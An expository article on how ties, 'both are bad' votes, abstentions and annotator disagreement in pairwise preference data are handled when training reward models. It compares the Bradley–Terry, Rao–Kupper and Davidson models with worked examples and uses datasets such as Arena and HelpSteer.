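# Ties, abstentions and annotator disagreement in the preference data behind reward models

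## Pairwise comparisons, reward models and the ways of having no preference

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores text by how good people would find it. Chatbot developers build one because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. The developers collect pairwise preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator judged better. They train the reward model to reproduce those judgments, then adjust the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of very short video clips, and RLHF became widely known with ChatGPT. According to the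 RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, it is now one of several training stages, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check.

The procedure takes answers of the form "A is better" or "B is better", but annotators sometimes call a tie, reject both responses, skip the pair or disagree with one another. The developer then has to decide how to handle a comparison with no clear winner.

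### From the annotator's screen to a score

Suppose a user pastes in their first short story, mentions that a magazine's deadline is Friday, and asks for feedback. Response A says bluntly that the first three pages should go, the narrator has no reason to be in the house, and the story is not ready. Response B gently praises the dialogue, suggests that the story might start a little later, and recommends one more draft before Friday. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses, then rates them against each other on a scale.

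Preference scales differ in whether they allow a tie. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Some early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, so the annotator must favor one response. This is a forced choice with degrees of strength added. Most developers discard the strength before training and keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected, so "much better" and "slightly better" become the same record. Meta used the strength of preference when it trained Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk with scale.

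Later work copied OpenAI's version, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four yields six pairs, and one of nine yields 36. For the reward model, they took a language model already trained to follow instructions, removed the last layer, which turns its internal state into a choice of next word, and trained it to output a single number. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so roughly one comparison in four would have come out differently with another contractor.

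### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the scores to the annotators' picks. Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of the two responses. The chance that an annotator prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The probability that A is preferred depends only on the difference $r_A - r_B$, called the reward margin. Christiano and colleagues point out that chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other. The probabilities of preferring A and preferring B add up to one, so the model assigns no probability to a tie, although statisticians have long had extensions that do.

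Training looks for scores that make the recorded picks likely. For a pair with a chosen response $c$ and a rejected response $r$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r).$$

| Reward margin of A over B | Chance that an annotator picks A | Loss if the annotator picked A | Loss if the annotator picked B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
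| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Every pick pushes the margin towards the chosen response. The push weakens as the margin grows, but it never stops. If the story pair occurs only once in the data, with A chosen, no finite margin is the best fit, because a larger one always fits better. The rest of the data keeps margins moderate, and here reward modelling differs a good deal from chess. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) compares reward modelling with a public leaderboard on which 130 chatbots met in 1.7 million contests, an average of more than 26,000 for each chatbot. In a preference dataset, each response typically gets one comparison, so its score has to come from features that it shares with other responses, such as bluntness.

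A reward margin near zero is ambiguous. If annotators chose the blunt answer in half of the similar pairs and the gentle answer in the other half, the margin between blunt and gentle settles around zero, whether every annotator chose nearly at random or half of them firmly wanted bluntness and the other half strongly disliked it.

The formula also doesn't set a zero point. Adding five to both scores leaves every predicted probability unchanged, so the formula doesn't define a score at which a response becomes acceptable. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

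### From scores to the language model

In the last stage the language model writes responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from. A result that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take from earlier work gives the ideal outcome of this stage. For two responses to the same prompt it implies

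$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the trained model writes the response, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a margin of 1 makes the blunt answer about seven times as likely, relative to the gentle one, as it was before. A margin of 0 leaves their ratio alone. The margin on pairs like the story pair therefore decides how far training moves a chatbot's manner of giving feedback, and in which direction.

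Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges this equation to compute a response's score from the language model, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that cancels within a pair. Rafailov and colleagues put that score into the Bradley–Terry loss and train the language model on the preference pairs, with no separate reward model.

### Five annotators who press "tie"

Give the two pieces of feedback to five annotators whose screen has a "tie" button, and let all five press it.

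One of them finds the responses equal because both tell the writer to start the story later and to revise, and she doesn't mind the difference in tone. Another thinks that a writer with a deadline on Friday needs the plain truth, but also that a beginner who gets response A may never write a second story, and he cannot rank either concern above the other. A third thinks A is better if its criticism of the first three pages is fair and B is better if the pages are fine, but she reads little fiction and cannot judge them. A fourth dislikes both responses because neither mentions that the story is twice the magazine's word limit. The last chose "Tie" without reading the responses because it was the quickest way to the next item.

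The dataset now contains five identical entries, but only the annotator who judges the responses equally good is indifferent. One can check for indifference because any real improvement to one of two equally good options makes it better than the other. If response A had also caught a mistake in the story's timeline, she would have picked A.

A torn annotator is in conflict because he has strong considerations on both sides and has not resolved them. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person as having several priorities, each with its own ranking, and treat conflict and indifference as separate hidden states behind an answer. Their example of conflict is a runaway trolley that will spare either your mother or 1,000 other people, and their example of indifference is one that will spare either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. Their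 definition of indifference is somewhat narrower than the ordinary one because it requires that no priority meaningfully support either side. In ordinary speech, people can also be indifferent between two things with real merits if they weigh them up and judge them equal.

An uncertain annotator thinks one response may well be better but doesn't know enough to say which. An hour with a good editor would probably settle the matter for her. It might not help the torn annotator, who could agree with everything the editor said about the responses and still be torn.

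Incomparability, unlike these three, is a relation between the options, not a state of mind. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Even with sound estimates of what he could contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him, he found neither option better. Wang also argues that the two are not equal, because a slightly larger contribution to the war would still not decide the matter. Conflict is a reason to suspect incomparability but does not establish it, since a person who is torn may not have finished thinking. Philosophers mostly call such options "incommensurable", and they disagree about what explains the relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of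 Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes three views. On the first, no comparison holds between the options. On the second, they stand in a fourth relation called parity, alongside better, worse and equal. On the third, there is only vagueness in words like "better". A training pipeline handles a tie the same way whichever view is correct.

The other two annotators fit none of these terms. One dislikes both responses, which is a judgment of their quality. She may still prefer one to the other, but she could not record that with the "tie" button. The other annotator did not read the responses, so he has no opinion of them.

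### What a single score assumes

In decision theory, completeness is the assumption that for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Hamadi and Kaci (2019), in *Preference Reasoning in Matching Procedures*, a paper on French university admissions, define the possible cases using one relation, "at least as preferred as", written $\succeq$. If $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not, the person strictly prefers A. If both hold, the person is indifferent. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable, which completeness rules out.

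A reward model satisfies completeness even before training. If $A \succeq B$ means $r_A \geq r_B$, then at least one of $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq A$ holds for every pair of responses, because one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other. More annotation cannot change this. Wang makes the same point about AI agents in general, that a single overall reward function presupposes completeness. The problem does not depend on how finely graded the scores are. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz notes in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* that even numbers that only indicate rank cannot represent items for which neither $A \succeq B$ nor $B \succeq A$ holds. For the same reason, replacing Bradley–Terry would not help by itself. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to order responses correctly, and they train some with ordinary classifiers instead, but those models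 still assign each response one number.

A margin of zero does not adequately represent an annotator who is torn between two responses. If an improvement to response A then raises its score by 1, the model predicts that 73% of picks will go to A, but the annotator may be just as torn as before.

The RLHF Book calls the Bradley–Terry model a useful approximation that often works well, and a chatbot has to send the user some reply even when there is no best one. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and its close relatives are the special case of their own model in which all the evidence reduces to one score difference and any indecision becomes noise between two decisive answers. Forcing people to choose is justified if they fit that description. Otherwise, a forced choice at best hides the conflict, and at worst leads the person to answer arbitrarily and the learner to draw the wrong conclusion.

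The early RLHF system of Christiano and colleagues let raters mark two clips as equally good or report that they were unable to compare them, instead of picking one. It stored an "equally good" answer as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the margin towards zero. It left out "unable to compare" answers, so the data would have omitted both annotators who were torn and those who could not tell. To allow for carelessness, the system assumed a flat 10% chance that a rater answers at random. It had no option for annotators who disliked both clips.

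## What "tie", "both bad" and skip options record

On Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed chatbots side by side, and presses one of four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed about 1.8 million of these votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Ties made up 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" made up 17.0%, so more than a third had no winner.

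Arena mainly uses the votes to rank chatbots. According to its *FAQ*, it fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena also shares conversations from tests of unreleased chatbots with the companies that built them, to help those companies improve their models.

### Answer options in preference datasets

Datasets made for training reward models give annotators different options for recording a judgment. In MultiPref, four annotators judge each of about 10,000 pairs. Each annotator either calls a tie or marks one response as slightly or significantly better (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *Diverging Preferences*, 2025). *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26.3% of the individual judgments after excluding very long responses.

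For HelpSteer2, the chipmaker NVIDIA had annotators score each response separately from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, so a tie appears only as two equal scores. The same annotators then compared the two responses directly, with no option to call a tie. They rated one response "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or chose "Neither response is valid". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) published those comparisons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer set of more than 40,000 pairs, for which NVIDIA kept the same seven options.

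NVIDIA left out the tie option to stop annotators from avoiding a choice and to make them look more closely at small differences. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) adds that human preference datasets rarely have an indifference option because a "neither" answer seems to carry no useful information about either response.

OpenAI's early datasets allowed ties. *WebGPT* (2021), on a model that answered questions using a web browser, used five options with "Equally good" in the middle. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues encouraged their contractors to give responses of similar quality the same rank. Anthropic and Meta required annotators to choose. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dataset of 2022 has over 160,000 pairs, each with one preferred response. The HelpSteer2-Preference team cites it, along with Llama 2, as the inspiration for dropping the tie. Meta's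 annotators for *Llama 2* (2023) had to pick a response but could then call it "negligibly better/ unsure". An annotator might use that label after seeing almost no difference, or after suspecting a large one without being able to tell which response was better. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) dropped "unsure" and made "marginally better" the weakest level.

The table gives the shares of answers without a clear winner. It includes one dataset outside chatbot training, Webis-ArgQuality-20, in which crowdworkers made 13,952 comparisons of debate arguments. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used this dataset to test language models as judges.

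| Dataset | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | Tie | 18.7% of votes |
| Arena, May 2023 to August 2024 | Both are bad | 17.0% of votes |
| MultiPref | Tie | 26.3% of judgments |
| HelpSteer2 | Equal helpfulness scores | about 27% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Average of "slightly better", either way | 33% of pairs |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Average of zero | 22% of pairs |
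| Webis-ArgQuality-20 | Tie | 14.4–17.6% of comparisons |

These projects used different prompts, chatbots and annotators, so comparing them doesn't show which format produces more ties. No HelpSteer2-Preference annotator could choose zero, so the 22% of pairs that averaged zero are ones where some annotators preferred one response and some the other. NVIDIA gives no separate figure for "Neither response is valid", but skips and "neither" answers together left fewer than 10% of the pairs with under three usable judgments.

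### When people call a tie

Many ties probably come from questions that both chatbots get right. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of Arena votes, in which roughly 30–40% were draws. They had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on prompts rated least difficult and 35% more likely on those rated most objective. If someone asks for the boiling point of water at sea level and both chatbots answer 100°C, the voter has little reason to prefer either answer.

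Tang and colleagues also found that the gap between two chatbots' overall ratings barely affected the chance of a draw. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) appears to find the opposite. Across pairs of chatbots with at least 200 decisive Arena votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, but it rose to 21.1% for pairs that beat each other about equally often. The two analyses measure closeness differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Differences in what counts as a draw may also contribute. Ties and "both are bad" votes together make up 35.7% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed, within the 30–40% range, so Tang and colleagues' draws probably include both. Two chatbots can fail the same prompt even if one is generally much stronger, so mixing those failures with true ties would weaken any link to closeness.

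### Why "both bad" is not a kind of tie

A tie concerns the order of two responses, whereas a "both bad" label concerns their level. Chen and colleagues model the difference with an acceptance threshold. Write $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the quality of the responses as the voter sees it, and $t$ for the lowest quality the voter will accept. The voter presses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < t,$$

that is, when even the better response falls short.

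Suppose a voter's threshold is 5, and suppose a reward model has somehow learned scores that match the voter's own view of each response.

| Scores of A and B | Reward margin | Bradley–Terry chance of picking A | Voter's button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 0 | 50% | Tie |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 50% | Both are bad |
| 9 and 8 | 1 | 73% | A is better |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 73% | Both are bad |
| 4 and 1 | 3 | 95% | Both are bad |

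Two excellent responses and two terrible ones have the same margin, so the Bradley–Terry model treats them identically. "Both are bad" doesn't correspond to a single margin; in this table it appears with margins of 0, 1 and 3. In the last row, the voter can easily see that A is better, but a "both are bad" vote doesn't record that. A developer who counts "both are bad" as a tie therefore loses the information that the responses were poor and records them as equal when they may not have been. *RAT* (2024), a paper on combining step-by-step reasoning with document search, counted these votes as ties when it scored human judgments from an Arena-style screen.

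Votes on Arena show that people's judgment of how good two chatbots are can change without changing which one they prefer. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of chatbots whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed flat. In 2024, the stronger chatbot's share of the decisive votes did not change either. The rise also appeared when they compared each voter's earlier and later votes, and it remained after they controlled for the kind of prompt. The most likely explanation is that better chatbots elsewhere raised people's standards. Across the whole site, the share of "both are bad" votes hardly moved, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, because the chatbots were improving too. A "both are bad" vote therefore depends more on when it was cast than a vote for A over B does.

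The threshold for rejecting both responses also differs between datasets. Arena voters set their own, but NVIDIA reserved "Neither response is valid" for severe failures. Its example is a question about the time in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. One response says 8 pm and the other 10 pm, but the right answer is 4 or 5 am the next day. The second response is two hours closer, but NVIDIA didn't want annotators to pick a winner on that basis. If both responses do what the user asked without a critical error, the annotator has to choose one. The annotator who disliked both pieces of feedback on the short story, because neither mentioned the word limit, could press "both are bad" on Arena but would probably have to pick one under NVIDIA's rules.

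### Learning from approval instead of comparison

Some training methods don't need pairs. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced in 2024, trains a language model on single responses marked as desirable or undesirable. It could use a "both bad" label directly, by treating both responses as undesirable.

Votes from the other buttons are harder to convert into labels for individual responses. If voters follow the threshold rule, a vote for A means that A is acceptable, but B may or may not be. A developer who marks every losing response as undesirable would reject the response with an 8 in the third row of the table along with the one with a 1 in the last. A tie suggests that both responses are acceptable, since the voter could have used a separate button to reject them. Real voters may not follow the rule, though, and some will pick the better of two unacceptable responses.

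There are also practical obstacles. Standards rise, so an undesirable label from 2023 doesn't mean quite the same thing as one from 2024. Chen and colleagues suggest correcting for this by comparing people's judgments of unchanged chatbots across the two periods. The log of 1.8 million votes contains no prompts or responses, so nobody can train on it as it stands. NVIDIA removed every pair from HelpSteer3-Preference that any annotator had marked "Neither response is valid", so the dataset lacks the labels KTO could most easily use.

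### Reasons for abstaining

An annotator may skip a comparison because she doesn't know enough chemistry to check either response, has two minutes left to read 2,000 words of contract law, or doesn't want to rank two racist jokes. She may also understand both pieces of feedback on a short story but be torn between honesty and encouragement.

None of the interfaces above has separate answers for these four reasons. The robot and Atari system of Christiano and colleagues did separate "equally good" from being unable to compare, a distinction most later datasets don't make. Annotators in *RAT* had a "Skip" button but weren't asked why they pressed it. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to skip a prompt when the task was very unclear, so many of their skips probably reflect an unclear prompt rather than a hard comparison. HelpSteer2 annotators could skip pairs they were unable to rate effectively,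 which might cover any of the four reasons. Researchers who use language models as judges sometimes merge the reasons on purpose. A prompt in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) has the model answer D both when the responses are equally good and when it cannot decide.

Developers have put more effort into preventing abstentions than into recording the reasons for them. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA wanted science annotators with relevant degrees and code annotators with work experience in software, and it encouraged all annotators to look facts up online. It also filtered out unsafe prompts and responses, which removed much of what people might refuse to judge. OpenAI asked applicants to label InstructGPT data which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable judging for sensitive speech. Its labeling screen displayed the total time spent, which could help spot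 rushed work. These measures do little for an annotator who has the knowledge, time and willingness to judge but can't decide between the responses.

Some datasets contain indirect evidence of conflict. MultiPref annotators compare responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness as well as overall. If someone prefers A for truthfulness and B for helpfulness but marks an overall tie, conflict is a reasonable guess, whereas ties on all three suggest indifference. *Beyond the Binary* (2024) asked annotators whether the prompt has a single correct answer, whether the two responses are clearly different, and how ten users would split between them. If an annotator finds the responses clearly different but expects a 5–5 split, similarity between the responses can't explain any indifference. But the last question is about other people's preferences, and an even split doesn't mean that any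 of the ten users is torn.

Careless votes are harder to detect. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a vote from someone who doesn't care often looks the same as an arbitrary vote on two responses that are hard to tell apart. In its experiments on Arena data, making 10% of the votes apathetic moved two of three chatbots by five places in the ranking. The paper recommends asking voters for written reasons. NVIDIA asks for a sentence or two with each preference, which helps to explain the answers people give.

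### What annotators do when they are torn

OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluation of InstructGPT cover cases where two responses are about equally helpful but untruthful or harmful in different ways. Labelers had to rank the response more likely to harm the user lower, or mark a tie if the task didn't make clear which one that was. Such a tie records a comparison that the labeler could not settle, but it gets the same label as a tie between responses of similar quality.

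Most instructions try to settle conflicts between criteria in advance by ranking them, and the ranking can change which response a labeler chooses. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting InstructGPT's training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. A labeler comparing a helpful response with a safer one could therefore follow the instructions both times and give opposite answers.

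NVIDIA had annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference judge responses by instruction following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. If two responses were still tied, annotators had to prefer the shorter one, and use their own judgment only if the lengths matched. If none of the four criteria settles the choice for the annotator who was torn over the short story, he picks the shorter piece of feedback, and the dataset records a slight preference for it. An indifferent annotator would do the same. The reward model then learns a small preference for brevity, even if neither annotator had one.

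### Whether the format changes the answers

HelpSteer2 comes closest to a test of removing the tie, because its annotators judged the same pairs in both formats. About 27% of the pairs had equal helpfulness scores. When annotators had to choose, 45.5% of those pairs showed a consistent preference for one response. HelpSteer2-Preference interprets this as support for the idea that direct comparison picks up differences too small for a five-point scale. That may be right, but the rule about length weakens the evidence. If several annotators see a tie and follow the rule, they will all choose the shorter response, and their agreement will look like a shared view of quality.

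In 7.6% of the samples, the annotators' written reasons did not state which response was better. Some of these annotators wrote that the two responses were equal, although the form had no option for a tie.

Annotators' training may matter as much as the options they are given. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference, and both groups had the same seven choices. Preferences from Scale AI's annotators cluster around "better" in each direction, while those from Translated's cluster near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments. They also note that Translated's annotators may have had easier prompts, so the cause is uncertain. On Arena, changes to the page seem to have had little effect. Chen and colleagues checked the share of "both are bad" votes around eleven major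 changes and found jumps no larger than on dates without one.

When language models act as judges, the wording of the prompt affects how often they choose a tie. Ocampo and colleagues gave models the same debate arguments with different prompts, and the share of ties varied widely, reaching as high as 92%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a model's tie as well calibrated when people don't commit to either response, and as a loss of information when people agree on a winner, so more ties are not necessarily worse.

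A cleaner test with human annotators would use the same pairs for everyone, with no rule about length, and randomly give some people a tie button and others a forced choice. None of these datasets includes such a test, although researchers studying kidney allocation have run experiments in which people could decline to choose.

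## The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models of ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, so anyone with ties in their data has to drop them, convert them into something else or use another model. Statisticians faced this choice in taste tests long before chatbots existed, because people often can't tell two coffees apart. Bradley (1982), one of the model's two namesakes, explains in his survey *Paired Comparisons* that the right treatment depends on the purpose of the experiment. For a simple test of whether people favor either of two products, dropping the ties gives the most powerful test. Ties matter when estimating a product's market share, because people with no preference between the products are still customers.

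Bradley describes two ways to build ties into the model. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper published one in 1967 and R. R. Davidson published the other in 1970. Both keep a single score for each item and add one number that controls how common ties are.

The formulas are shorter with the strengths of responses A and B, $a = e^{r_A}$ and $b = e^{r_B}$, than with their scores, $r_A$ and $r_B$. The Bradley–Terry probability of picking A is then $a/(a+b)$. If A is twice as strong as B, the reward margin $r_A - r_B$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

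### Rao and Kupper's threshold

Rao and Kupper began with what happens when a person compares two things. Suppose that an annotator perceives the margin between two responses with some error, and call the perceived difference

$$D = r_A - r_B + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ varies from one judgment to the next. If $\varepsilon$ follows the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then the chance that $D$ is above zero is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$. An annotator who picks A whenever $D$ is positive therefore behaves exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.

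Rao and Kupper objected that people's senses are not sharp enough to pick up very small differences. They added a tie threshold, $\eta$, on each side of zero. The annotator picks A if $D$ is above $\eta$, picks B if $D$ is below $-\eta$, and calls a tie in between. The chance of picking A becomes $\sigma(r_A - r_B - \eta)$. With $\theta = e^{\eta}$, the three probabilities are

$$P(A) = \frac{a}{a + \theta b}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{b}{b + \theta a}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\theta^2 - 1)\,ab}{(a + \theta b)(b + \theta a)}.$$

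The probability of a tie is one minus the probabilities that A wins and that B wins. A's probability of winning is its Bradley–Terry probability of beating an opponent $\theta$ times as strong as B, and the same holds for B with the roles reversed. When $\theta$ is 1, the threshold is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The same idea extends to scales with more than three answers. *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) places several cutpoints on the perceived difference $D$, so that a small $D$ gives "no preference", a larger one "mild preference" and a very large one "strong preference". With three answers, this is the Rao–Kupper model.

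### Luce's axiom and Davidson's tie weight

Davidson's model has no account of perception behind it. It starts from a rule about choice that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. If each option $i$ in a set $S$ has a strength $\alpha_i$, the chance of choosing it is

$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{k \in S} \alpha_k}.$$

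If people choose blunt feedback twice as often as gentle feedback when they see only those two, the axiom says that this ratio stays the same when a third option is added. With only two options, the formula is Bradley–Terry, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) notes that some researchers call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model for this reason.

The axiom does not always hold for real choices. If the third piece of feedback is the gentle one with a few words changed, it will probably take most of its votes from the gentle one, and the odds between blunt and gentle will shift.

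Applied to a screen with a "tie" button, the axiom requires $P(A)/P(B) = a/b$, just as if the button were not there. Davidson added a second requirement, that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two wins. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, so for 2 and 8 it is 4. The two requirements settle the model. The first means that $P(A) = ca$ and $P(B) = cb$ for some number $c$, and the second then gives $P(\text{tie}) = \nu c\sqrt{ab}$. Since the three must add up to one,

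$$P(A) = \frac{a}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{b}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{ab}}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$ controls how common ties are, and setting it to zero gives Bradley–Terry. Papers define $\nu$ differently. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use both models to train language models in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. They write the tie weight as $2\nu\sqrt{ab}$, so their $\nu$ is half the one here.

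Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out that the geometric mean has the same units as the strengths, so doubling both strengths leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged. The arithmetic mean has that property too, but a tie weight proportional to $(a+b)/2$ would make ties equally likely for every pair, however unequal the two strengths.

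### A worked example

When the strengths are equal, the Rao–Kupper model with $\theta = 2$ and the Davidson model with $\nu = 1$ both give each of the three outcomes a probability of one third.

If A is twice as strong as B, then under Rao–Kupper A wins with probability $2/(2 + 2 \times 1) = 0.50$, B wins with probability $1/(1 + 2 \times 2) = 0.20$, and the probability of a tie is the remaining 0.30. Under Davidson, the weights for A, B and a tie are 2, 1 and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, and dividing each by their total of 4.41 gives the probabilities.

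| Strengths of A and B | Model | A wins | Tie | B wins | Wins for A per win for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 1:1 | Davidson | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2:1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| 2:1 | Davidson | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 2 |
| 10:1 | Rao–Kupper | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 17.5 |
| 10:1 | Davidson | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 10 |

The models nearly agree at 2:1, but at 10:1 Davidson's gives almost twice as many ties. At 100:1 it gives 9%, against 1.5% for Rao–Kupper. The reason is visible when the tie formulas are rewritten in terms of the chances of winning:

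$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1)\,P(A)\,P(B), \qquad \text{Davidson: } P(\text{tie}) = \nu\sqrt{P(A)\,P(B)}.$$

As B's chance of winning shrinks, the probability of a tie falls in proportion to that chance under Rao–Kupper, but only in proportion to its square root under Davidson. A tie on a very uneven pair is therefore less likely under Rao–Kupper. At 100:1, the loss for a recorded tie is about 4.2 under Rao–Kupper and 2.4 under Davidson, so a tie recorded carelessly on such a pair distorts a Rao–Kupper fit more.

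The square root also affects how ties count in estimating the strengths. In the equations Bradley gives, a Rao–Kupper tie counts as a full win for each side, and a Davidson tie as half a win for each. Firth and colleagues point out that, as a result, when every item in a tournament meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items exactly as a league table would with two points for a win and one for a tie, whatever the value of $\nu$.

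### Whether there is a winner, and which one

Davidson's formula for a win splits into two factors:

$$P(A) = \underbrace{\frac{a + b}{a + b + \nu\sqrt{ab}}}_{\text{is there a decision?}} \times \underbrace{\frac{a}{a + b}}_{\text{which way?}}$$

At a strength ratio of 2:1, the chance of a decision is 0.68, and two thirds of decisions go to A, so A wins with probability 0.45. The two-thirds share is given by the Bradley–Terry formula. If Davidson's model is right, a developer who discards every tie and fits Bradley–Terry to the remaining votes will still estimate the correct strength ratio, though from less data.

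The Rao–Kupper model does not split this way. When the two responses' true strengths are 2:1, the decisive votes run 2.5:1, so a Bradley–Terry fit to those votes would estimate a reward margin of 0.92 instead of the true 0.69. At 10:1, it would estimate 2.86 instead of 2.30. The fit still ranks the two responses correctly, but it overstates the margin because the threshold turns small perceived differences in either direction into ties, and a larger share of the judgments favoring the weaker response rest on small differences.

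Even in Davidson's model, the two factors share the same strengths. A tie is evidence that two items are close, so fitting all the parameters at once moves the estimated strengths of tied items closer together. *Drawn Games and Tied Pools* (2025), whose applications include chess, argues against this and recommends estimating the strengths first, then holding them fixed while estimating how often games are drawn. The choice matters if many ties have causes other than closeness.

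The two models also make different predictions about what people who press "tie" would do without the button. Suppose a forced choice removes the threshold and changes nothing else about the judgment. At 2:1, A's share under Rao–Kupper would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, so A would take 0.17 of the 0.30 that had been ties, or 56% of them. Under Luce's axiom, A would take 67% of the former ties, the same share as of the decisive votes. The gap is wider at 10:1, where A would take 64% under Rao–Kupper and 91% under Luce's axiom. An experiment that randomly gave some annotators a tie button and others a forced choice could distinguish between these predictions, which is another reason to run one.

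Bradley thought the choice between the models was a matter of intuitive appeal, since they give very similar results in practice. That is fair for most pairs, but less so for very uneven pairs or when someone plans to discard the ties and use the size of the margins.

### Are ties likeliest between equals?

Despite their different starting points, both models make a tie most likely when the strengths are equal. With $k = a/b$,

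$$\text{Rao–Kupper: } P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\theta^2 - 1}{1 + \theta^2 + \theta\,(k + 1/k)}, \qquad \text{Davidson: } P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + \sqrt{k} + 1/\sqrt{k}}.$$

Each denominator is smallest when $k$ is 1, where the chance of a tie is $(\theta - 1)/(\theta + 1)$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu/(2 + \nu)$ under Davidson. So under either model, ties can't be more common on an uneven pair than on an even one, whatever the parameter's value.

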